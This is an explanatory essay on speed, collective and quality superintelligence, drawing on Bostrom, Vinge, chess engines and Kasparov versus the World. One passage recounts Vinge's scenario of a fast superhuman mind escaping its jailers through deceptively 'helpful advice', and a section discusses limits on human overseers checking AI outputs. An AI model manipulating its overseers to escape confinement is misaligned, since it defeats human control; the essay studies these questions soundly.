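# Speed, collective and quality superintelligence: three kinds of cognitive advantage

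## What speed, collective and quality superintelligence mean

Superintelligence means a hypothetical mind that far outperforms the best human minds across many general kinds of thinking. A chess program does not count, because it beats people at only one task. The definition does not specify how such a mind would be better, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three possibilities in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence thinks faster than we do, a collective superintelligence consists of many minds working together, and a quality superintelligence thinks better, in the sense that it grasps things we do not. Bostrom acknowledges that the concept could be divided in many other ways.

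An office job shows why the division is useful. Suppose 1,000 reports must be read within ten hours, and each takes a competent reader one hour. One ordinary reader will get through ten of them. A hundred ordinary readers will finish in time, and so will a single reader who works a hundred times as fast. But if one report rests on an error that none of these readers can understand, they will all miss it, because catching it takes better understanding rather than more readers or more speed.

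### Thinking faster

A speed superintelligence, in Bostrom's definition, "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". He uses "much" to mean something like several powers of ten, so the hundredfold reader is at the very bottom of the range. His standard example is an emulation, a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular human brain. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

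To such a mind, the outside world would seem nearly frozen. Bostrom imagines someone thinking at 10,000 times the normal rate who watches a dropped teacup fall toward the carpet for several hours. (A fall from a table takes about 0.4 seconds, so it would actually seem to last a little over an hour.) The fast reader in the office experiences a milder version of this. In ten hours she does 1,000 hours of reading, about half a year of full-time work, but if a report's author takes an hour to return her call, the wait feels like 100 hours. At a speed-up of a million, a message crossing the globe at the speed of light would seem to take as long as a jet flight does now, so Bostrom expects very fast minds that need to talk to settle in the same building.

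Bostrom thinks such speeds are possible because electronic hardware is much faster than biological hardware. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while light, which can carry signals between electronic processors, travels 300 million metres a second. Slow signals also limit the size of a brain. For any two parts of a brain to exchange a message and a reply within a hundredth of a second, they can be no more than 60 centimetres apart, and Bostrom puts the largest possible volume at 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet and still exchange signals within that time.

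The factor of ten million is not a forecast of how much faster a machine would think. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, quote Bostrom's figures and point out that the brain has no central clock, that clock speed alone does not determine how well a processor performs, and that the brain does far more of its work in parallel. An emulation would also spend many processor cycles on every event in every neuron. The figures do support a narrower claim about serial tasks, whose steps must follow one another. By Bostrom's count, a brain can complete little more than a hundred sequential steps in under a second, and perhaps only a few dozen, while a processor can complete far more.

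### Working in numbers

A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller minds whose joint performance, across very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Bostrom considers this idea less tidy than speed superintelligence but more familiar, because firms, research fields and countries already solve problems that no member could solve alone. Groups do best at parallel tasks, which members can divide up and work on at the same time, especially when someone can check each part separately.

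Reading the thousand reports is about as easy to divide as work gets, provided that each report can be understood on its own. But suppose that report 40 contradicts report 871, and that the staff have divided the reports at random into piles of ten, one for each reader. The chance that one person has both is 9 in 999, a little under 1%. The hundred readers will probably have to compare notes to find the contradiction, which takes time, while the fast reader has read both reports.

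Bostrom's example of a collective superintelligence is the civilization of MegaEarth, an imagined planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in every 10 billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. The example assumes that the number of geniuses and what they achieve both grow in proportion to population, which is far from certain.

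Bostrom deliberately sets a high bar for collective superintelligence. Increasing the world's population by half would not meet it, nor would a better format for academic conferences. The bar is also relative to the early twenty-first century. Compared with the humanity of the Pleistocene, which was at least a thousand times smaller, today's humanity might come close to qualifying. The definition doesn't require a collective to be wise. A huge, well-coordinated workforce could invent almost anything and still neglect the precautions it needs to survive.

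### Thinking better

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in what it can understand or work out. Bostrom concedes that the idea is murky, since nobody has experience of a mind smarter than the smartest humans, so he explains it by looking at less capable minds.

A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above animals such as elephants and chimpanzees. Speed and numbers cannot fully explain the human advantage over other animals. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, ants live in large, orderly societies, and trainers have worked intensively with chimpanzees and dolphins, yet none of these animals has complex language or makes long-range plans. Something in the architecture of the human brain must therefore account for much of the gap.

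His other comparison is with people who lack one particular ability. Someone with congenital amusia cannot recognize a simple tune but may be normal otherwise, because they are missing a piece of specialized circuitry rather than general brainpower. There may likewise be talents that all humans lack, and a mind that had them could do a great deal that we cannot, even with no more computing power than a human brain. The staff who read report 612 are in something like this position. Trazzi and Yampolskiy conclude that engineers who limited an AI's hardware until it thought at human speed could still end up with a qualitatively superintelligent system.

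### Vinge's faster mind and stronger mind

The contrast between a faster mind and a better one is older than Bostrom's book. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) used it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* while arguing that nobody could confine a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being under house arrest with jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. Three such years are about a minute and a half for the jailers. Vinge called a mind that is only faster than a human one "weak superhumanity", though his example shows that it could still be dangerous.

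Vinge argued that "strong superhumanity" would take more than running a mind faster. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would produce any human insight. He thought the result might differ if the mind were cleverly rewired first and then sped up. A 1998 transhumanist *FAQ* uses the same example to distinguish weak from strong superintelligence, but cautions that the line between them may not be clear-cut.

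Vinge had no collective kind. His essay mentions large computer networks that "wake up", but as one of several routes to a superhuman mind. Bostrom also excluded groups at first. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom wrote that companies and the scientific community don't fit this definition, because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By 2014 he required superiority only across "many very general" domains and defined the collective kind as a type of system, so a group can now qualify if it performs well enough, which companies still do not.

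### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom compares the three kinds of superintelligence by their direct reach, meaning the tasks each could do itself, and their indirect reach, meaning the tasks each could do by first building another kind.

Bostrom doesn't rank the three forms by direct reach, because so much depends on how fast a speed superintelligence is and how clever a quality superintelligence is. Other things equal, a speed superintelligence should do better at long serial tasks, and a collective one at parallel tasks and work that combines many perspectives and skills. He calls quality superintelligence the most capable form "in some vague sense", since it could solve problems that are, for practical purposes, outside the direct reach of the other two. The parts of such problems all depend on one another, so nobody can solve or verify them piece by piece, and they may require concepts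 too deep for people to discover or use. As an analogy, he suggests that an office building full of literary hacks might never produce *In Search of Lost Time*.

Bostrom holds that all three forms have equal indirect reach, because any of them could in time develop the technology to create the others. His book describes some of the intermediate steps. Emulations that ran at 100,000 times human speed and had a six-month lead over their rivals would have 50,000 years of thinking time to work out how to build a safe AI. Programmers could add neurons to parts of an emulated cortex and see whether it performed better. The members of a collective could become so closely integrated that they formed a single mind of higher quality. By the same reasoning, present-day humanity has the same indirect reach if we can eventually build a superintelligence, though any of the three forms would create the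 other two sooner than we could create the first.

The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) called this an odd conclusion, using vastly speeded-up intelligence as his example, and his complaint has some merit. Vinge's dog would build nothing at any speed. The equality therefore requires a starting mind that can already do science and engineering. A speed superintelligence meets this condition by definition, since it can do whatever a human mind can. The equality also requires that more time can overcome the obstacles to building a better mind. If those obstacles resemble the error in report 612, extra centuries will not help. Bostrom's claim on this point is a reasonable conjecture.

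Counting indirect reach could also make the notion of superintelligence empty. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe that people could count as superintelligent at any task if they were free to build a superintelligence first and hand the task over. They avoid this by requiring an artificial superintelligence to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to do it in perhaps a tenth of the time. In the office example, the deadline also rules out indirect reach. The reports are due in ten hours, so a plan to breed, train or build a better reader by next year doesn't help, and only direct reach counts.

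### Grace's objection

Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book in 2014, doubted in her notes on this chapter (*Superintelligence 5*) that the collective kind belongs beside the other two. She wrote that a baker can be better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Similarly, a mind can do the same intelligent things faster, or do things that are more intelligent. Collective intelligence seemed to her to be a means to one or the other, although she allowed that it might have benefits she had not thought of.

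Grace then compared a group with a single fast mind. The group needs a task that it can split, generally puts more effort into communication, and cannot finish any one piece of work as quickly. For example, a person working at ten times normal speed can find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the usual time, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one would. It seems to follow that a comparably fast mind can do anything a group can do, at least as well. She considered one counterexample, that people bring varied knowledge and approaches to a group, and answered that a single fast mind could take varied approaches at different times.

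This is persuasive as an account of what makes a mind better, and Bostrom partly concedes it when he allows that a tightly knit collective can become a quality superintelligence. But it would be hasty to dismiss the value of having more minds.

A reader who goes over report 612 twice tends to repeat her own mistake, while a second reader may not share her blind spot. Deliberately switching to a fresh approach is harder than Grace's answer suggests. Extra people are also easier to get than extra speed, since an employer can hire a hundred people but no person reads at a hundred times the normal pace. A machine might read that fast, but the employer would then have to trust it.

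The line between one mind and many is blurred for software. Genewein and colleagues note that a single artificial superintelligence might consist of millions of running copies, and they set their threshold above large groups of experts partly to avoid having to say where an individual ends and a collective begins. Programs can be copied exactly, memories included, and the copies can share what each has learned, which removes much of the communication overhead that Grace counted against groups. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence as the same thing, because an AGI could achieve all three forms. This confuses what a machine could become with what it is, since a program that could run a hundred times faster doesn't have that advantage until someone runs it at that speed.

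### Three questions for an overseer

If the reports in the office example were the outputs of an AI system, their readers would be overseers. An oversight task is work in which people, or tools they trust, check, correct or stop an AI system. The office example leads to three questions about anyone who takes on such a task.

Suppose an overseer has ten minutes to read a report and prevent the damage it warns of. An ordinary reader needs an hour. Ninety-nine colleagues could help by each taking a few pages, but then nobody would have read the whole report. A reader a hundred times as fast would finish it in 36 seconds and still have time to act.

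Whether the overseer can cover everything is a separate question. With ten ordinary readers instead of a hundred, the staff get through only 100 of the 1,000 reports, so a fault in a randomly chosen report has a 90% chance of going unread, however able the readers are. Either more readers or faster ones would solve the problem.

The overseer must also be able to judge correctly. Nobody on the staff can do this for report 612, even though they have enough time and have read every page. They need a better reader, or a way to make the problem understandable to the readers they have.

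Time can be measured in hours and coverage in reports read, but judgement has no natural unit, so researchers mostly use scales that compare people or players with one another. One is the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of how widely a trait spreads around its average. IQ tests set the average at 100 and one SD at 15 points. On a bell-shaped distribution, about one person in six scores above 115, one in 44 above 130, and one in 740 above 145. An average person who gained one SD would therefore score higher than roughly 84% of the population. The scale stops working at the very top because there are too few people to compare with. An IQ of 190, six SD above the average, corresponds to about one person in a billion, or eight people alive today.

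The other scale is the Elo rating, which chess players use and which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player leads another by D points, the formula for the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player whose rating equals the opponent's has an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises it to about 0.76. With a lead of 400 points, the power of ten in the formula is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A lead of 800 points gives 0.99. Unlike IQ, Elo isn't defined relative to a human population, so it can place a machine far above every person, but only at the game in question. Ratings also depend only on results, so two players can reach the same rating by different means, one by seeing more in a position and the other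 by calculating faster.

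## Speed against judgement: fast emulations and chess engines

An emulation that runs at 10,000 times human speed does 80,000 hours of thinking in an eight-hour day. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 40 years of full-time work, or about a full career. At a million times human speed, the same day holds 8 million hours, or just over 900 years of nonstop thought. Someone with that much time might not need to be any cleverer. Whether time can replace better judgement is partly a philosophical question, but researchers can measure some of the answer with board games.

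### The slow outside world

Bostrom claims that an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a human brain could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic is right, since four hours at that speed equal 40,000 hours, or 20 working years. An emulated historian whose archives were all online might manage it, but an emulated biologist could not, because many human cells take about a day to divide, and that day would feel like 27 years.

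The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as far as the other parts allow. The same is true of a mind. If a fraction w of a project consists of waiting for the outside world, and thinking becomes k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

A project with 900 days of thinking and 100 days of experiments has a w of 0.1. At k = 10,000, the thinking shrinks to about two hours, but the experiments still take 100 days, so the project finishes only ten times faster. Raising k to a million would save only part of those two hours.

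A very fast mind would therefore try to wait less. It could plan its experiments more carefully or replace some with simulations. *Superintelligence 5*, Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, adds that such a mind might cope partly by being very tiny or virtual. Speed gives its full advantage only where thinking is the whole job, as in pure mathematics or chess.

### Could enough speed amount to better judgement?

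In 1936 Alan Turing analysed computation by imagining a person who follows fixed rules with pencil and paper. Such a person could carry out the steps of any computer program. If a better mind is a computation, then a person with enough time and paper could work through it and reach the same answers. A speed superintelligence has enough time, so on this reasoning a fast enough human with good notes could do anything a quality superintelligence could do.

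The physicist David Deutsch reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers". He thinks that any mind that can create explanations can in principle understand anything that anyone can understand, and is limited only by its speed and memory, which computers could increase.

The argument from Turing's clerk is sound in principle, but the simulation would be very slow. If the clerk completes one step a second and each processor cycle counts as one step, the clerk needs 63 years to reproduce one second of work by a processor that runs at 2 billion cycles a second. At 10,000 times human speed this falls to a little over two days, and at a million times to 33 minutes. A large AI system uses many such processors, or chips that do far more per cycle, so even the fast clerk would simulate the better mind slowly.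 Bostrom claims only that the other forms of superintelligence cannot solve some problems in practice, and these figures are consistent with that.

Somebody also has to find the rules before the clerk can follow them. A fast thinker could look for the program of a better mind by trying candidates blindly. But each extra binary digit in a program's length doubles the number of candidates, so a 10,000-fold speed-up would let her search programs only 13 digits longer, and a millionfold speed-up only 20. Real inventors don't search blindly, but how much better they do depends on their judgement about where to look, which extra speed was supposed to replace.

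The clerk can follow the rules without understanding what they achieve. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 by imagining a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. His written replies convince people outside that they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. Searle used the example to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. Some critics answered that the whole system of man, rules and paper might understand Chinese, even though the man does not.

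A fast human who executes the program of a better mind is in the same position. She becomes the hardware for a quality superintelligence, which is a case of indirect reach. In the office example, suppose a reader works through a program that finds the error in report 612. The correct answer will appear on her paper, but she will have to take it on trust.

Deutsch can answer Vinge's example of the speeded-up dog by saying that dogs are below the threshold for creating explanations and humans are above it, so more time would help humans but not dogs. The example doesn't show whether speed is enough for a human mind, and no experiment has, since nobody has spent a thousand years on one problem. Mathematicians have sometimes worked on one problem for centuries, but each generation also brought fresh minds to it. Even if Deutsch is right about what people can eventually understand, a quality superintelligence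 would still have a large advantage over anyone who needed an answer this year.

A critic could go further and deny that there is such a thing as quality superintelligence. Explanations of how machines might surpass us tend to mention faster components, larger memories and the ability to copy and share knowledge. The critic can say that these are all better equipment for the same kind of thinking, and that calling the result a higher form of intelligence makes it sound more mysterious than it is. And if a machine could never explain an answer to people, however long they had, the critic can argue that we would have no good reason to call the answer intelligent. The critic could still consider such machines dangerous, because a system with badly set goals, great speed and control of a power grid could do enormous damage with ordinary intelligence.

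In practice, most of the distinction survives this criticism. Quality superintelligence requires only vastly better understanding, not answers that nobody could ever explain, and an explanation that takes ten years is no use to a reader with ten hours. The critic's stronger point is that nobody has shown a machine advantage that is different in kind from speed, memory and training. But training should be considered separately from speed and memory, because it can make a slower program beat a much faster one, as it did in chess.

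### AlphaZero against Stockfish

Grace suggested drawing a curve for each task to show how performance rises with each of the three kinds of intelligence, but she noted that nobody knows how to multiply the quality of a mind by a given factor. Board games come close to providing such curves, because programmers can vary a program's thinking time and its training separately and measure the result with Elo ratings.

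In principle, a program could play chess perfectly without judgement by following every line of play to the end. But the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about 10^120 possible games. Even for a program running 10,000 times faster, searching them all would take as long as searching 10^116 games at the original speed. Every practical program must therefore stop its search early and estimate who is winning.

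Stockfish, the open-source program that won the 2016 computer chess championship, made these estimates with little computation. It weighted features that people had designed, such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king, and added them up. AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, used a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many internal numbers that training adjusts. For each position, the network estimates the result of the game (v) and gives every legal move a probability (p). A search then explores the promising moves more deeply and produces revised probabilities (π).

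AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and random play, and improved by playing against itself. The training procedure adjusted the network's internal numbers, θ, to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result of the game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The first term shrinks as the network predicts the result more accurately. The second shrinks as its initial guesses get closer to the moves that the search preferred, and the third discourages very large internal numbers. Over many games, the network learns to suggest immediately the moves that previously took a search to find. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training.

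AlphaZero and Stockfish first played 100 games at one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Critics complained that the conditions handicapped Stockfish, so DeepMind ran a longer match. ChessBase, a chess news site, described the new conditions as much better for Stockfish, which now had 44 processor cores, 32 gigabytes of memory for storing its analysis, and tables of solved endgames. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *AlphaZero* (2018) that AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, drew 839 and lost six. Its score was about 57%, which the Elo formula converts to a modest lead of roughly 52 points, although frequent draws compress the Elo scale in top-level chess.

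AlphaZero searched surprisingly little, examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. The researchers then cut AlphaZero's thinking time as well. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, a Chess.com news report, AlphaZero stayed dominant when Stockfish had ten times as long to think, and Stockfish began to outscore it only with thirty times as long. With the tenfold difference in time, chess24 noted, AlphaZero made better decisions after examining one ten-thousandth as many positions. The two engines must therefore break even when Stockfish examines between 10,000 and 30,000 times as many positions as AlphaZero.

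These ratios overstate the advantage of judgement because they are based on the number of positions searched, not the work done on each. AlphaZero's network did far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish's sum of features, and it ran on four chips built for that arithmetic. With each program on the kind of hardware it was designed for, AlphaZero's advantage was equivalent to having between ten and thirty times as much thinking time. The matches also show that speed can make up for weaker judgement. Stockfish came out ahead when it had thirty times as much time as AlphaZero, even though its evaluation of a position was no better than at equal time.

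A thousandfold lead in positions examined helped so little partly because possibilities multiply with depth. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves. A program that examined all of them would need 35 times as many positions to look one turn further ahead, so a thousandfold lead would add less than two turns. Real engines ignore most moves and gain considerably more, but each extra turn still multiplies the number of positions they must examine. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who studied AlphaZero's games, said that traditional engines "can drift" in positions with no concrete solution to calculate. He thought AlphaZero was at its best in those positions.

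Human players examine the fewest positions. According to VentureBeat, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, told reporters that a grandmaster probably looks at about 100 positions per decision. At one minute per move, AlphaZero looks at 3.6 million. A grandmaster emulated at 10,000 times human speed would have nearly seven days to think in that minute, and at 100 positions per minute of thought she could examine a million. She might well beat AlphaZero, but nobody can test this. Her judgement of each position would still be human, and the seventh day of thought about a single move would probably help less than the first.

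Chess engine developers have stopped choosing between fast search and trained judgement and now combine them. In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that runs fast enough on ordinary processors to preserve most of the engine's speed. They first trained such networks on the results of Stockfish's own searches, and have since dropped the hand-designed features. Stockfish had reached version 17.1 by 2025, the release cited in *ChessQA* (2025), a test of how well language models understand chess. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, also still competes at the highest level.

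### The exchange rate between training and thinking

AlphaZero's judgement came from a great deal of computing, so in this sense a player with better judgement has done much of the thinking in advance. Silver and colleagues generated AlphaZero's practice games on 5,000 specialised chips over about nine hours of chess training, or about 45,000 chip-hours. In a match game at the 2018 time limits, it used about 13 chip-hours, so the practice games took as much computing as some 3,500 match games.

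Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much thinking during play this advance work can replace. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks of different sizes to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 versions of the networks at various stages of training and rated them by having them play about 700 million games against one another.

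On the 9×9 board, a program trained with a tenth as much computation had to search about 15 times as much during play to reach the same strength. At that rate, a program with a hundredth of the training would have to search about 225 times as much. If the rate held without limit, thinking 10,000 times as fast would make up for having about 2,500 times less training.

Jones's data don't support going that far. The searches he compared ranged from one position to 512, far short of a 10,000-fold increase. For any one trained version, playing strength followed an S-shaped curve as search increased, rising steeply in the middle and then levelling off. A speed-up can thus close a moderate gap in training, but these curves give no reason to think it can close every gap.

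Jones was surprised at first that computation during training and computation during play could replace each other so easily, because he had thought computation during play was much less demanding. His explanation is that a search during play has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might arise. Training therefore makes most sense when the computation it requires can be spread over many cases, and a long search makes most sense when a single case matters a great deal.

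He also found that strength rose smoothly with training, without the jumps that might occur if a network suddenly hit on a key insight. Within the range where training helped, each tenfold increase in computing added about 500 Elo points, and a program with twice its opponent's computing won about two-thirds of the time. Jones notes that the odds are the same in a simple game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing and the highest number wins. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in the board games Connect Four and Pentago.

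Hex has simple rules and no hidden information, and every game has a clear winner. A program can also easily play millions of practice games. Few problems outside games are like this, so the figure of 15 for 10 may not hold beyond small Hex boards. More generally, speed and judgement can be traded for each other over some range, but researchers have to measure the rate for each task.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

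People don't have AlphaZero's computing power, but they might be able to learn what it found. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal workings, which gives people some common ground to start from, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

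They treated a concept as a direction, d, in the space of the network's internal numbers. When AlphaZero chooses a line of play, its search also produces inferior lines that it rejects. The researchers compared the network's internal numbers along the chosen line (a⁺) with those along the rejected ones (a⁻), and looked for the simplest direction that separates them:

minimise ‖d‖₁, subject to d · a⁺ ≥ d · a⁻ at every step of the line

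‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of d's components, and keeping it small means the concept involves few of the network's internal numbers. For concepts that AlphaZero's plan avoids, the inequality is reversed.

Most directions found like this are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that seldom picked the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because human games could account for those concepts as well as AlphaZero's games could, which left about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

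The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues names the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find the best move in 12 or 16 positions covering three or four concepts. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's calculations but no verbal description of the concepts. Finally, they tried to solve new positions illustrating the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

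| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Taken together, the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51, or from 25% to 47%.

One of the positions illustrates what they were learning. White has a bishop to develop, and the grandmaster put it on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoking Black to drive it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn push weakens the defences around Black's king, so several moves later White can safely give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Without that weakness, the same sacrifice loses the game. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever"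 and explained what it achieved. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

The players did not learn some of the other concepts. In one, AlphaZero accepts having fewer pieces in return for space and activity. A grandmaster found the right move in one such position before any teaching, but afterwards rejected AlphaZero's move in a new position because Black had a reply that seemed to keep its extra material. AlphaZero calculated further and found that this reply left a Black rook badly placed. Across the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, did equally well on three and did worse on two.

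Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and with only four players it can't be more than that. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance could shift the average) of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the mixture of gains and losses across 13 concepts implies at least 0.3. An error of that size would still leave some evidence of improvement, but it would be less certain.

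A bigger problem is that the human part of the study had no control group. The researchers did use a control when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, and lessons on a concept worked much better than lessons on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The grandmasters, however, may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players this experienced are less susceptible to it. The researchers also didn't test whether the grandmasters would have found the same moves unaided with more time, which they would need to know to compare speed with teaching.

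The study gives some reason to think that people can learn from a better mind without matching its computing power, at least when they are already experts and someone has selected teachable ideas. It provides little evidence about the ideas that the filters removed. Even after the teaching, the grandmasters still disagreed with AlphaZero on 27 of the last 51 positions. They were better at recognising good ideas than at finding them, and could often explain why a move was strong once they saw AlphaZero's calculations, even when they had missed it themselves.

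## Numbers against judgement: Kasparov versus the World and teams of AI agents

A large group should have an advantage in chess if good moves are easier to recognise than to find, because only one member has to find each move. Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, tested this idea publicly in 1999, when he played one game over the internet against everyone who wanted to vote on the opposing moves.

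### Kasparov versus the World

Microsoft hosted the game, which began on 21 June 1999. Kasparov played White, and each side took about a day per move. The World Team's voters had 18 hours to submit their choices, and the team played the most popular move. Another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten an internet crowd in 1996, so to help the voters avoid early blunders, the organisers appointed four coaches to recommend a move each turn. Microsoft presented them as the next generation of chess champions: Étienne Bacrot, 16, Florin Felecan, 19, Irina Krush, 15, and Elisabeth Pähtz, 14.

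More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part at some point. Marko and Haworth (1999) estimate in *The Kasparov-World Match* that the number of voters quickly grew to about 5,000, and that 90% to 95% of them saw only the coaches' recommendations. The rest gathered on a discussion board, where 10 to 20 people became the regular, respected analysts. These figures come from an insider, since Marko was the team's volunteer editor.

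Krush worked with the discussion board far more than the other coaches did. *Kasparov versus the World* describes how she built a public analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves and replies, and kept adding the suggestions and refutations that people posted. The tree saved contributors from repeating one another's work and gave voters reasons to back her recommendations.

Her influence began with Black's tenth move, a queen move that nobody had played in a recorded game. Krush and Regan recount in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (1999) that she found it on an old pocket chess set, showed it to her trainers, posted it on the discussion boards and e-mailed Pähtz about it. Pähtz also recommended it, while the other two coaches wanted something else (The Independent, 1999). The queen move won with 53% of the vote, and Kasparov later called it "an important contribution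 to chess".

From then until move 50, the voters followed Krush every time. On moves 18 and 26 they did so even though the other three coaches all recommended the same alternative, and on move 26 her choice won by only 42.61% to 42.14%. Slashdot's *Chess Dispute*, a reader's post on a technology news site, reports that the World played her recommendation on 53 of its first 57 moves.

By move 50 each side had a queen and only a few pawns, and the position was a draw with perfect play. On move 51 the voters rejected Krush's recommendation, and some people claimed to have rigged the vote by voting repeatedly. Microsoft replied that this was impossible, so a team member named Martin Sims showed that he could cast 5% of the votes for a later move by himself. Modern databases, which give the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces, show that the World could still have drawn until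 its 54th move. Krush then recommended advancing a pawn, the voters agreed, and the move lost. The other three coaches had recommended moves that would have drawn.

Four moves later, a delayed e-mail kept Krush's recommendation off the website for part of the vote, and a different move won by 49% to 44%. Many team members blamed the e-mail for their defeat, but the databases show that her move would also have lost. The World Team resigned on 22 October, after Kasparov announced on his 62nd move that a computer had found a forced checkmate.

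The game was closer than this ending suggests. According to Marko and Haworth, the fatal pawn move allowed a forced checkmate in 83 moves, and Kasparov did not find the win when he analysed the game straight afterwards. He said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other, called it the greatest in the history of chess, and thought the World deserved a draw. He also revealed that he had been reading the World Team's discussion board while he played.

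### What the numbers contributed

Kasparov's rating in July 1999 was 2851, the highest of his career. Krush, the coach whose moves the World Team usually adopted, did not reach her highest rating, 2502, until 14 years later. Even at that rating, she would score only about 0.12 points per game against him by the Elo formula, so the World Team played far above her level.

Some of the World team's extra strength came from having a day for each move, whereas a tournament player has minutes. Much of the rest came from a few strong players. The English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman proposed the 15th move. The Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, who won a world championship while the game was under way, persuaded Krush to look again at the 16th and found the 18th. Most voters contributed no ideas, and a minority ignored good advice. On move 47, 15% voted for a move that would have lost, even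 though the coaches all agreed on a different one.

But the strong players joined in because the game was open to everybody, and the wider group caught some of their mistakes. On move 19, a team of Russian grandmasters published a recommendation, but participants on the discussion board found a flaw in their analysis and the voters chose another move. Having more players therefore helped mainly by making it more likely that somebody would find a good idea or notice a bad one. The World team still needed Krush's analysis tree and her standing with the voters to turn those ideas into moves.

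One game can't show how much each part mattered, and Kasparov wasn't strictly alone, since he sometimes consulted two other grandmasters. A repeat today would be even weaker evidence about people, because any voter can now consult a chess engine. *Before Vishy Vs. The World, There Was Kasparov Vs. The World*, a Chess.com article, suggests that the strength of these engines is the biggest change since 1999.

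### When voting works

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet analysed majority voting in 1785. Suppose that n people choose between two answers, that n is odd, and that each person is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

Here k is the number of people who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Three voters who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority 64.8% of the time, and 101 such voters do so about 98% of the time. Under these conditions, numbers can replace judgement. Voting together, about 40 of these voters are as reliable as one expert who is right 90% of the time, and about 130 are as reliable as one who is right 99% of the time.

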